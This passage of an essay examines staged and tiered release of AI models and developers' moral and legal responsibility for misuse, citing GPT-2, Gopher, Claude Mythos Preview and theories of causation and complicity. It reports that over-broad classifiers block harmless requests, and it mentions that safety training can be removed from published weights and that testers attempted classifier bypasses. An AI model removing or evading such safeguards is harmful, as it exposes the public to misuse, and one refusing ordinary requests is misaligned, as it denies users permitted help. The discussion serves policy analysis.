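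A forum that can't tell people from programs could verify everyone's identity, but its members would lose their anonymity. They could instead listen only to people they already trust, which Zelikman thought would entrench echo chambers. He therefore wanted OpenAI to withhold the model from the public, share it with some non-profit institutions for specific research, and give lawmakers time to respond. He conceded that a copy would probably appear within months.

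Zelikman said he would have supported delaying release for a fixed number of months if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in that time, but he did not. This is a serious problem for his position, because if nobody uses the delay, its only benefit is to postpone the harm. OpenAI's timeline for the first six months mentions its testimony to Congress but no new law.

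Seger and colleagues applied the argument to much more dangerous models. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm up to 2023, but expected that some models would soon help people make biological weapons or attack power grids and hospitals. They concluded that developers should not publish the weights of such models, "at least not initially", but might do so later, once society was more resilient and safeguards had improved.

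They also explained why openness might not favour defenders, as it often does with ordinary software. When volunteers find a bug in an open program, they can usually fix it and send out the repair. Flaws in an AI model take longer to study and are harder to fix, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards or train the model to do new harmful things. A model that behaves well on the developer's computers may behave differently after someone else has retrained it, so a year of safe early hosted access is weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish.

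### What a delay costs

Even if a developer eventually releases a model, people lose the benefits they would have had during the delay. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, supported its decision to delay releasing the full GPT-2 model but was sad that tinkerers couldn't build things with it. That loss was modest for a text generator in 2019, but it would be larger for a model that can speed up the search for a drug, since some patients would die during the delay.

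A delay can also change what other developers regard as normal, which is harder to reverse than the delay itself. The EFF feared that private laboratories would learn from OpenAI that they could withhold their work. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until gpt-oss in 2025. It also had commercial reasons for this, so the GPT-2 delay is unlikely to be the whole cause.

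The developer also does not fully control when the delay ends, because the weights may leak, as those of Stable Diffusion did. That risk grows with the number of partners, but a developer needs partners to make the delay useful. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

The irreversibility argument supports a delay that has a purpose, people assigned to carry it out, and a condition for ending it. The delay in releasing GPT-2 had all three by May 2019, though the research was limited. DeepMind's decision to withhold Gopher doesn't fit this description, because the company offered no staged release or date.

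### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use.

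The comparison with responsible disclosure, which the EFF had rejected for GPT-2, works well here. Someone can repair each software flaw, and once users have installed the repair, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw. A finite delay can therefore reduce the danger, but not remove it, because programmers keep writing new flaws and many users are slow to update.

Anthropic also had better evidence than OpenAI did in 2019. It publicly described three of the flaws after the maintainers repaired them. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now. Outsiders could check part of the claim in April and more of it as repairs came out. But Anthropic chose who could use the model, and everyone else had to trust its account of the rest.

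The defenders did use the time. By early June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). That figure includes every flaw found, whether or not it has been repaired, and attackers can still exploit any that haven't been.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The company had at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). The public release excluded the dangerous cyber capabilities (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5, and an older, weaker model answers those about hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry. Anthropic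 reserved a version without the hacking safeguards, Mythos 5, for its Glasswing partners.

Anthropic offered rewards to outside testers, who found no universal way around the classifiers in more than 1,000 hours of attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were too broad and would block harmless requests. A biology student who asks an ordinary question about cells may get the weaker model, which is a drawback of releasing early.

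OpenAI didn't know whether people would misuse GPT-2, and released it in full after seeing little sign that they had. Anthropic was already convinced that Mythos was dangerous, so it waited until it had built safeguards that it trusted. OpenAI's approach makes sense only if early misuse would be visible and tolerable, so it wouldn't suit a model that can break into most of the world's computers.

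They also released different things. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, while Anthropic offered hosted access to Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers are separate from the model, so anyone who had the weights could run it without the classifiers. Nine weeks was long enough to prepare a service with safeguards, but that is very little evidence of how long a developer should wait before publishing the weights of such a model.

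Three days later, on 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, which showed that a hosted release can be undone. It restored access on 1 July, after the government had lifted the order. According to a company statement quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The EFF's 2019 complaint applies here too, though this time a government asserted the danger. Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5, and Mistral's Guillaume Lample presents open weights as a protection against this kind of withdrawal.

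### Release in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, proposes tying the openness of each model to an assessment of its risks. Government safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would work out what level of ability is dangerous and how to test for it. Developers could publish the weights of models below that level, which would probably include most models.

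Above it, a developer could let approved researchers download the weights if the scientific benefit was clear. The UK Biobank, which holds health data on volunteers, already vets researchers in a similar way. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can't handle the weights. Anthropic's programme for security professionals has had three levels of access since October 2026, but all of them are hosted, so participants don't download the weights.

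Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can keep its risks under control. Ben Brooks would put the burden of proof on those who want a restriction. The two rules lead to the same decision when a model is plainly safe or plainly dangerous, but to different decisions when it is new and nobody has measured its abilities well. In that case, the fact that an open release cannot be undone is a reason to prefer the rule from Özcan and colleagues, as long as somebody is doing the measuring. If the safety institutes have no staff or no access to the model, the rule could keep a harmless model closed indefinitely.

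Approved downloads are the weakest part of the plan. A biobank leak harms the people in its records, but if one approved researcher leaks a model's weights, anyone can get them and the approval process no longer limits access. For the most dangerous models, a sandbox seems safer, even though it rules out some of the research that EleutherAI wanted to do.

Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier, and that most of the world would then never have access to them. To justify that outcome, a developer would have to show that the danger is real and that no safeguard or preparation is likely to reduce it enough. What the developer might learn from waiting isn't a sufficient reason.

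## The argument that misuse is someone else's problem

Plans for staged and tiered release assume that preventing misuse is partly the developer's job. Howard disagreed in his 2023 essay. He argued that most regulation works through liability. People who do something bad get in trouble, but if they used a general-purpose tool that somebody else made, "the tool-maker doesn't get in trouble". Howard wanted the law to treat AI model developers the same way.

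Someone who takes this view could be relying on any of three arguments:

1. *Free choice.* A person who does harm freely and knowingly is the one responsible for it. A swindler who uses a language model does harm freely and knowingly. Therefore the swindler is responsible for the fraud, and the developer is not.
2. *Neutral tools.* A tool with many uses is neither good nor bad, and only its uses can be. A general-purpose language model is such a tool. Therefore we can judge what people do with the model, but not the developer for supplying it.
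3. *Division of labour.* The job of preventing a harm belongs to whoever can do it best. Businesses that deploy models, regulators and the police can prevent misuse better than developers can. Therefore preventing misuse is their job.

None of these arguments depends on whether someone else would have released a similar model anyway. They also lead to different conclusions, because the free-choice argument is about blame and the division-of-labour argument is about duty.

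### The swindler's free choice

The best-known defence of the free-choice argument is H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). As Summers explains in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (2018), they started from how people ordinarily talk about causes. People say that a short circuit or a dropped cigarette caused a house fire. They don't mention the oxygen in the air, although there would have been no fire without it. Hart and Honoré concluded that people treat two kinds of condition as causes: abnormal events, and free, deliberate human actions.

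Suppose one person creates a situation and a second person exploits it to do harm. On Hart and Honoré's account, the first person did not cause the harm if the second acted freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, and the two were not working together. This holds even if the second person's act was likely.

A fraudster who uses published Gopher weights to write begging letters to pensioners meets all of these conditions. Nobody forced him, he planned the letters, he knew they were false, and he had no dealings with DeepMind. Publishing the weights would be a condition of the fraud, as oxygen is of a fire, but not its cause in Hart and Honoré's narrower sense.

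Honoré later gave a reason for this limit in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005). If we were responsible for everything that would not have happened without us, we would have to share all our successes and failures with other people. A student who passed an exam could claim no more credit than the parents, teachers and doctor who made it possible. By the same reasoning, the electricity company and the swindler's old English teacher would be as responsible for the fraud as the swindler.

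But people do sometimes have to answer for what others freely choose to do. The legal scholar Weinrib discusses a decorator who left his client's house unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief ransacked it. The decorator argued that the theft was the thief's doing. The court rejected this because he should have guarded against theft. The legal philosopher John Gardner gives another example in his encyclopedia entry, *Causation in the Law*. A government department took young offenders on an outing, where they vandalised some yachts. The department could not escape responsibility by pointing to the offenders' choice, since the vandalism was rather predictable.

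The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a general principle that the more predictable a person's act is, the less it relieves whoever made it possible of responsibility. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, defends this principle against Hart and Honoré. An act may be predictable because people often do such things, or because we know something about this particular person. For example, someone who leaves a loaded gun with a man who has just threatened to shoot his neighbour can't plead that the shooting was the man's own choice.

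A developer that publishes a model's weights knows nothing about the people who download them, but if there are enough of them, it can be nearly certain that somebody will misuse the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people download the model and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of intending fraud. The chance that at least one of them intends fraud is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, which is more than 99.99%.

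Feinberg also considered how strong a push the second person needed, and on this point his view is more favourable to developers. *Novus Actus and Beyond* illustrates a strong push with a woman who poured acid over her former lover. After many months of pain and worsening disability, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, and doctors agreed. His choice was careful and informed, so Hart and Honoré's formula suggests that she did not cause his death. The article argues that she did, because only the ruin of his life could have brought him to that choice (the jury did not convict her of murder). Publishing weights puts no such pressure on anybody, and a person who turns to fraud because a new tool is available was probably quite willing to begin with.

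Gardner similarly argues that we bear more of the risk for what we give others a reason to do than for what we merely give them an opportunity to do. If a police officer comes to investigate a burglary and steals the householder's wallet, the burglar created the opportunity but is unlikely to have to answer for the theft.

The decorator is the hardest case for the free-choice argument. He gave the thief only an opportunity and knew nothing about him, yet he was liable for the theft because he had a duty to leave the house reasonably secure. If a developer has a duty to take precautions against fraud, it can't excuse itself by saying that a swindler chose to commit fraud, because the precautions are meant to guard against that choice. The swindler's choice is a good defence if the developer has no such duty, but the free-choice argument can't settle whether it has one.

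Some legal theorists try to settle such cases by asking whether the harm was within the risk that made the conduct wrong. Honoré points out that this depends on how we describe the risk. If someone blocks a footpath, and a stranger pushes a walker who has to go along the canal instead into the water, we could describe the risk of the detour as including being pushed or as only that of falling in. A developer might likewise say that it was guarding against false or offensive output, not fraud. DeepMind could hardly say this about Gopher, since its own researchers included malicious use among the dangers of language models. Still, describing a danger doesn't by itself create a duty to prevent it, just as knowing about stabbings doesn't by itself give makers of kitchen knives a duty to prevent them.

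Holding everyone involved responsible would also be a mistake. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a paper on AI systems that break into computers, discusses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's proposal that everyone who causally contributed to a bad outcome bears full moral responsibility by default, whatever they intended. Other considerations can override that default, but the electricity company would start out fully responsible. The paper adds a more useful test: blame ordinarily requires the ability to foresee the harm and enough power to prevent it. Someone who builds a hacking tool around one language model may no longer be able to foresee or prevent the harm if a user later replaces that model with another.

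A developer that has published its weights also has little power over what happens next. But it had that power when it decided to publish, and it could foresee misuse in general, if not the swindler's particular letters. It therefore can't excuse itself by saying that it is helpless now. It can fairly say that the swindler committed the fraud and deserves most of the blame, and that a developer which took reasonable precautions is not to blame merely because a determined criminal got round them.

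### Knives, lock picks and made-to-order weapons

*On Guns and other Devices* attributes the argument "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" to the National Rifle Association, an American gun lobby. Philosophers call the general idea the neutrality thesis. *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* explains it with a knife, which one person may use to commit murder and another to peel an apple for someone who is starving. According to the thesis, we can morally judge both acts but not the knife.

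Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, and Heyndels found few explicit defences of it. One clear exception is Joseph Pitt, who argued for it at length in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014). *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* describes people outside philosophy who infer from the thesis that nobody should stop the creation of new technology, because only its users are to blame for the results.

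Howard applies similar reasoning to AI. He writes that a model is a mathematical function that takes in some numbers and returns others, and that it can do no harm until somebody connects it to something and uses it. He infers that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity".

One reply is that a tool's design affects what people do with it. *Thinking about Technology and the Technology of 'Thinking about'*, a response to Pitt, gives the example of a gun with a two-part trigger that only adult-sized hands can work. A child will find it harder to kill someone with this gun than with an ordinary one, whatever the child intends. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies similarly argues that guns make it much more likely that people will be killed in a particular way.

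Pitt's supporters could answer that these are facts about what guns do, and that the values still belong to people. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the supplier of a neutral tool has done nothing wrong. A shopkeeper who hands a knife to a man in the middle of a fight has done something very bad, even if the knife is neutral. Howard's inference has the same gap. Even if training a model harms nobody, publishing it is a separate act that may be wrong. Whether supplying a tool is wrong depends on what people mainly use it for, what the supplier knows about those people, how much the tool adds to the danger, and whether the supplier could easily have made it harder to misuse.

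People who make and sell kitchen knives have a strong case that misuse is someone else's problem. Nearly everyone who buys a knife wants to cook, the shop has no reason to suspect a particular customer, and someone intent on murder can easily find another knife. The maker also can't design a blade that cuts meat but can't hurt people.

A lock pick is a less clear case. Locksmiths need it and hobbyists enjoy it, but it is made to open locks without the key, which is also what a burglar wants to do. Without a pick, a burglar may have to give up or make a lot of noise. It seems reasonable to expect a seller to take a little care, perhaps by asking trade customers who they are.

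The neutral-tool argument is very weak when a weapon is made to order. If a customer tells a gunsmith whom he wants to kill and the gunsmith builds a pistol for that purpose, the gunsmith knows the user, the use and the victim, so the pistol's other, harmless uses would not excuse him.

A model with about the same reading comprehension as Gopher had in 2021 is fairly similar to the kitchen knife. People would mostly use it to summarise documents, answer questions or draft ordinary letters, and a swindler who wants one begging letter can write it without help.

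The comparison is weaker when the swindler wants ten thousand different letters. Before language models, he would have had to hire people who could read and write at least as well as a teenager, and any of them could have refused the work or gone to the police. A model lets him do without them, so it adds more to bulk fraud than one more knife adds to violent crime. Unlike a cutler, a developer can also train the model to decline some requests or filter requests to a hosted version, though people who hold the weights may be able to undo the training. These differences make Gopher somewhat more like a lock pick.

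A general-purpose model's place on this scale can also change. Someone who fine-tuned it on successful scam letters and sold the result to criminals would be much like the gunsmith, while the original developer would be more like a steelmaker, unless it knew of the plan. A model can also become more dangerous as its general abilities improve. Claude Mythos Preview could presumably suggest recipes, but it could also find serious flaws in every major operating system. A model's harmless uses don't remove the danger of an ability like that, and they are no reason to include it if the developer can leave it out, as Anthropic tried to do with the hacking abilities in its public release of Fable 5.

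The neutral-tool argument is still right that the mere possibility of misuse is no objection to a model, since people can misuse almost anything. A critic has to show that harmful uses are likely or serious enough to outweigh the good ones, which would have been difficult for a model like Gopher.

### Who is best placed to prevent the harm?

The division-of-labour argument resembles an idea that Honoré attributes to the legal scholar Richard Posner, that responsibility should fall on whoever can avoid the loss most cheaply. For example, a bank may notice that a pensioner who has never sent money abroad is suddenly emptying her savings account, while the developer of the model a scammer used to write to her knows nothing about the account.

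Rae and colleagues gave three reasons for dealing with many of a language model's harms after its initial training. The first is that developers can correct mistakes faster at that stage. Training a large model is so expensive that they rarely do it, but they can adjust a filter or fine-tune the model again fairly quickly. They may also need to correct the safety measures themselves. For example, attempts to remove offensive material from training text can accidentally remove text by or about marginalised groups, which makes the model worse at handling such text.

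DeepMind's researchers also argued that what counts as safe depends on the application. A chatbot should avoid abusive language, but a translation program may have to reproduce it so that the reader knows what the original said. Finally, they argued that one model may have several roles in the same application. It might write answers and also check them for abuse, and to check them well it has to be familiar with abusive text. The researchers used Gopher to write questions that provoked a chatbot version of Gopher into behaving badly, so that they could find its faults.

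These are good reasons, but they do little to show that misuse is someone else's problem. The examples are mostly about offensive language and unfair treatment, which a well-meaning business wants to avoid, but a swindler will not install the filter. Also, by "downstream" Rae and colleagues meant after the initial training, not after the model has left the company. Their downstream measures include monitoring and controlled or staged release, which are largely the developer's own work.

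They also said that whether a particular harm is best handled downstream is an empirical question. If nobody downstream can handle it in practice, they wrote, the mistake stays until the developer trains a new model. That is too optimistic for published weights, because the old model stays in circulation even after the developer replaces it.

GitHub (2024) applied the argument to open weights in its reply to a US government consultation. More than 100 million developers share software on GitHub's platform, and people share models there too, so the company had an interest in the outcome. It recommended that governments evaluate and regulate AI systems instead of models. A system is everything that surrounds a model in use, such as input and output filters and the other programs the model can operate. The same model may be harmless in one system and dangerous in another, so testing the model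 alone can miss risks and safeguards that come from the rest of the system.

GitHub divided the risks into reckless and malicious use. In reckless use, somebody trusts a system they shouldn't, as when an employer relies on a biased program to choose staff. GitHub argued that open weights add no risk here compared with closed models and may reduce it, because users who can inspect a model and its documentation can make better decisions. The case for regulating systems is strong for this kind of harm, because the employer chose the program, knows what it is for, and can stop using it.

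GitHub conceded that widely available models add some risk of malicious use, because a developer can't fully determine what happens to a model after release, and people whom a hosted service would detect or block may turn to an open model. It added that an open model could give real help to groups and individuals who can't train their own. In response, it proposed reviewing criminal justice policies and emergency plans for malicious use, and making society more resilient. It also expected people to learn from the spread of models how to protect themselves.

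Rules for AI systems are of limited use against the criminal who writes to pensioners, because he puts the system together himself, at home, and the regulator has no one else to order to add safeguards. Even a law aimed at honest businesses may leave gaps. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act deals with misuse only indirectly once a system is in use. Businesses that deploy high-risk systems must follow the instructions that come with them, and the Act has rules on things like manipulation and deepfakes. But it doesn't require these businesses to anticipate new malicious uses of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own).

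The argument works better where a criminal needs something from a law-abiding third party. In *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton discuss people who use versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion to make fake nude pictures of real people. They concede that there are too many potential offenders to police effectively. They also concede that nobody can fix an open model, whereas Microsoft quickly fixed a closed one that people had used to make such pictures of Taylor Swift. They still favor cracking down on the platforms that distribute the pictures over restricting the release of models, which they think is less justified and harder to enforce.

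Howard similarly suggests protecting sensitive equipment. If a desktop DNA printer could help someone make a dangerous germ, securing every such printer would be a big job, but he thinks it would be much smaller than restricting all the world's computers. But breaking into a computer network may require no laboratory or supplier, as GitHub acknowledged in a footnote on how hacking differs from making weapons. Downstream prevention is therefore most promising for biological weapons, which require materials, and for fraud, which requires a way to receive the money. It is weaker for hacking, where much depends on whether the victims have fixed their software.

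Publishing the weights also makes it harder for people downstream to do their share of the work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the developer can no longer see what people do with the model. A company that hosts its model may notice someone requesting thousands of begging letters, close the account and tell the police. A company that has published its weights can't do any of this for copies that run elsewhere.

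Some people who want to regulate mainly how AI is used accept that developers should still do part of the work of preventing misuse. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) proposes concentrating regulation on the use of AI in fields such as finance and healthcare, and warns against overburdening developers of open models. But it recommends that public agencies and companies test important open models for their usefulness to hackers before release, and proposes some protection from liability for developers who follow good practice. Özcan and colleagues ask developers, policymakers and specialists to share accountability, because separate efforts leave "blind spots and loopholes".

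Rae and colleagues and GitHub were discussing who should act, and neither claimed that a developer bears no blame for misuse. A bank that ignores an obvious fraud fails in its own duty, but that doesn't excuse a developer that neglected a simple precaution. The principle behind the division of labour also assigns some tasks to the developer. Before release, only the developer has the finished model, so nobody else can test it without the developer's help, and the developer usually decides whether to publish the weights.

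## The argument that the developer shares the responsibility

The developer's control over testing and release is the starting point of the case for shared responsibility, which has three steps:

1. Anyone who supplies a tool has a duty to take reasonable care if they can foresee that people will use it to harm others, and can reduce the harm at a modest cost.
2. The developer of a general-purpose language model can foresee misuse and can reduce some of it at a modest cost.
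3. Therefore the developer has a duty to take reasonable care.

This argument doesn't depend on the misuser being innocent, so the misuser's guilt can't cancel the developer's duty. If a landlord leaves the lock on a building's front door broken for months and a burglar walks in, the tenants can blame the landlord for the lock as well as the burglar for the theft.

Some scientists would reject the first step. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, uses the term "scientific isolationism" for the view that scientists may decide what to study and publish without morally appraising the likely uses of the results. Science academies from more than 60 countries took the opposite position in 2005, when they endorsed a statement on biological research that is reproduced in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced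 potential pandemic pathogens*. The statement's first principle is that scientists should always consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work, and that a good conscience doesn't justify ignoring possible misuse.

### What a developer can foresee and prevent

Misuse was a known risk in the field by the time DeepMind announced Gopher. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of it, and DeepMind's researchers had listed malicious use among the risks. The company could foresee that somebody would use a model like Gopher to write begging letters, though not who would write them or who would receive them.

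American courts have disagreed about whether such general foresight is enough. A therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence may have to take reasonable care to protect other people. Some courts have limited this duty to cases where the patient threatens an identifiable victim, while others have extended it to any foreseeable danger. The narrower rule makes sense for warnings, since a therapist can't warn a victim nobody can identify. But a developer can train a model to refuse to write fraudulent letters without knowing which pensioner would receive them.

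The cost of a precaution matters as much as foresight. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, ruling on a barge that had broken loose from its moorings, expressed the idea as a formula. A person who fails to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Few precautions remove a danger entirely, so in practice one should compare the cost with the part of the expected loss that the precaution prevents.

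In a hypothetical case, a developer that offers hosted access to a model expects swindlers to use it to steal $5 million a year. A team that looks for bulk letter-writing would cost $400,000 a year and prevent a fifth of the thefts. The developer should pay for the team, because it would save the victims $1 million a year. If the team prevented only 2% of the thefts, it would save them $100,000, and the developer could reasonably decide against it. A real calculation would also have to include honest customers the team cuts off by mistake.

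*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025), a report on a survey of researchers who build text generators, argues that researchers have a responsibility to learn how to avoid or reduce the harm their work does, because they may be able to prevent some of it. This is a sensible answer to a developer that says it doesn't know which precautions work. According to the report, not everyone has to make ethics the focus of their research, but they should keep up with current best practice.

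The argument supports testing a model for obvious abuses much better than it supports withholding the model. Testing costs little compared with training. Withholding may also cost the developer little, but it deprives everyone else of the model's benefits. A duty to withhold therefore requires evidence of much greater expected harm than a duty to spend a few weeks testing.

### What makes complicity greater or smaller

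A developer that neglects an easy precaution is to blame for its carelessness. This does not settle whether it is also complicit in the fraud, meaning that it bears some responsibility for the swindler's wrongdoing.

Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, distinguishes four degrees of complicity. From most to least serious, they are knowingly contributing to the success of an immoral act, causing or encouraging somebody else to commit it, encouraging third parties to tolerate it, and disagreeing with people who condemn it.

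Ehni applies the four degrees to a biologist who publishes a way to make a bacterium more dangerous, which attackers use some months later. None of the degrees quite fits, because the biologist didn't know about the attack and encouraged nobody, but he did create one of the conditions that made it possible. Ehni compares him to someone who leaves a pile of stones lying around. This is usually harmless, but if people nearby are looking for stones to throw through windows, and he should have known it, he may be negligent and bear a low degree of responsibility for the broken glass.

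A developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to a very large number of people. Most of those who download them want to build something, but the developer can be almost certain that a few intend to cause harm.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz emphasises purpose in *Complicity* (2000). He holds people accountable for a wrong when they intentionally take part in it, even if their part made no difference to the result. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), give more weight to what a person knowingly contributes, and treat complicity as a matter of degree. Together, these accounts suggest four questions about a developer such as DeepMind, if it had published Gopher's weights and a swindler had used them.

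DeepMind would have known that some people would misuse the model, but it would have known nothing about this swindler. It would have known much less than a gunsmith whose customer has named his intended victim.

Several steps separated the release from the wrong. The swindler would still have had to download the model, find the hardware to run it, collect addresses, write instructions and send the letters, and each step was his own decision.

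The developer's contribution would have mattered little to a single fraudulent letter but a good deal to bulk fraud, unless the fraudster could have obtained another model just as easily.

DeepMind would not have shared the fraudster's purpose, because it would have published Gopher for research or for its reputation and would have gained nothing from the fraud. A company that sells hosted access is in a more awkward position if it suspects that some of its best customers are committing fraud and keeps taking their money.

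On Kutz's account, DeepMind would not have been complicit, because it never joined in the fraud. On Lepora and Goodin's account, it might have been complicit to a small degree. On either account, DeepMind could still be held responsible for any carelessness, just as the tenants can hold the landlord responsible for the lock without showing that he was the burglar's accomplice.

Good intentions alone don't clear the developer of responsibility either. Many philosophers accept the doctrine of double effect, under which an act with a foreseen bad effect can be permissible. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, lists four conditions: the act must not be wrong in itself, the person must not intend the bad effect, the good effect must not come about through the bad one, and the good must outweigh the bad. Publishing a model like Gopher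 would normally meet the conditions about intention and means. The developer would still have to show that the good outweighed the bad, which again depends on the size of the harm and the burden of reducing it.

### Six duties from biology

Biologists faced this problem long before AI developers did, in what they call "dual-use" research, which people can use for good or for harm. In *Taking due care* (2008), Frida Kuhlau and colleagues examined six duties proposed for life scientists and asked which concerned harm that scientists could reasonably be expected to prevent. They concluded that scientists are responsible for preventing harm that is foreseeable and highly probable. Fraud with a widely available language model meets both conditions, at least if one counts the chance that somebody somewhere will commit it. The six duties apply unevenly to a model like Gopher.

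Kuhlau and colleagues thought that preventing bioterrorism was beyond what life scientists can be responsible for. Similarly, DeepMind could not be responsible for stopping all fraud by people who use its model, let alone fraud in general.

*Helping to respond to an attack.* They rejected this duty too. After a fraud committed with a language model, the police and the banks would handle most of the response. But a company that hosts its model may have records of what the swindler typed, and it seems reasonable to expect the company to help investigators who have a legal right to those records.

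*Considering the harmful implications of one's research.* They accepted this one, and it is the easiest to apply to a developer. It takes little effort, and the developer can do it before releasing the model. DeepMind did this in its paper on the risks of language models.

DeepMind kept to the duty not to publish or share sensitive information when it withheld Gopher's weights, but not when it described how it built the model. Kuhlau argued in her later thesis, *Responsible Conduct in Dual Use Research*, that scientists have a responsibility to restrict the spread of their findings occasionally, under certain conditions. That seems to make withholding permissible but not obligatory for a model that could help mainly with spam and begging letters, and could also be quite useful to honest people.

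*Overseeing and limiting access to dangerous material.* Kuhlau and colleagues counted protecting access to sensitive material, technology and knowledge among the more reasonable duties. A biologist can keep a dangerous virus in a locked freezer. The closest equivalent for a developer is to guard the model's weights against theft and let people use the model only on the developer's own computers.

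They also accepted the duty to report activities of concern, but a developer can report only what it can see, which is very little once other people run the model themselves.

The main weakness of this approach is the phrase "highly probable". A 1% chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic is not a high probability, but a developer that ignored it would be reckless. Hand's formula handles such cases better, because a very large loss can make up for a small probability. In her thesis, Kuhlau went further than the 2008 article and concluded that the precautionary principle (roughly, taking precautions against serious harm before its likelihood is certain) applies to dual-use research. The difference matters a great deal for a model that is good at biology, but hardly at all for Gopher, because its plausible harms were common and fairly small.

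### Would this condemn textbooks and compilers?

Critics can object that the argument would also make suppliers of ordinary products share responsibility for misuse. A chemistry textbook can help a poisoner, and criminals who write malicious software use compilers, the programs that turn code into instructions a computer can run. The suppliers of textbooks and compilers can foresee this, yet hardly anyone thinks they act wrongly.

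One answer is to limit the duty to especially dangerous things. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) suggests classifying a technology as dual-use only if it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malicious or negligent use. An ordinary textbook would not qualify, but a compiler might, because people have used compilers to build a great deal of damaging software. This test alone therefore doesn't remove the objection.

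A stronger reply to the comparison with compilers and textbooks is that their suppliers cannot reduce the harm much without ruining the product. A compiler usually cannot detect the purpose of the code it works on, and one that rejected everything suspicious would be useless to people who test computers for security flaws. A textbook that left out every poisonous substance would not teach doctors and factory workers which substances to avoid. A model's developer can often train it to decline a request for a fraudulent letter while still writing honest ones, although the training will be imperfect and people who have the weights may remove it.

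A model also does more of the criminal's work. A poisoner with a chemistry textbook still has to understand the chemistry, and someone making malicious software has to write the program before a compiler is useful. A language model gives a swindler a finished letter, and can write another for each new victim. This makes the model's contribution to the wrong more direct and more essential than the textbook's.

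The argument does have implications for some texts, and scientists have acted on them. In 2011 two research teams described mutated versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals through the air. *From Cases to Capacity?* (Edwards, Revill and Bezuidenhout, 2014) recounts that an American advisory board recommended removing details that could help someone misuse the work. The editor of the journal *Science* would agree only if the government produced a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them. Other researchers disputed the board's advice, and both papers eventually appeared in full. But the editor's condition shows that there was an option between printing everything and printing nothing, similar to the vetted access that some people now propose for model weights.

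People can still apply the idea of dual use too freely. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) describes how people use the term to accuse researchers of recklessness, which makes them keep quiet, or to justify broad restrictions that nobody has analysed carefully. A model that does little more than a spelling checker is like a compiler for this purpose, and its developer owes the public little beyond having considered how it might be misused. For a model like Gopher, the developer's duty was probably mostly to take easy precautions.

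### When many people contributed

Dozens of people worked on Gopher. If DeepMind had published it, others would have hosted the files, tuned the model and built programs around it before any swindler used it to write a letter. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) spreads responsibility for a model's output across users, developers, institutions and whole societies. This leads to what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which each contributor to a harm can blame the others and nobody answers for it.

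Edwards and colleagues report that scientists tend not to notice that their work could be misused, or find reasons to treat misuse as somebody else's concern. They also point out that scientists had publicly identified only a handful of experiments as potentially dangerous in this way, which gives outsiders little reason to trust the profession to regulate itself.

But responsibility doesn't have to shrink as more people share it. If ten lifeguards watch a child drown, each has failed completely. Kutz wrote his account for harms to which each person contributes very little. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many airmen took part that hardly any made a difference individually. DeepMind's staff would have shared the purpose of releasing the model, though not a swindler's purpose in using it. If the release was careless, those who knowingly took part in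 it could not excuse themselves by saying that it would have gone ahead without them.

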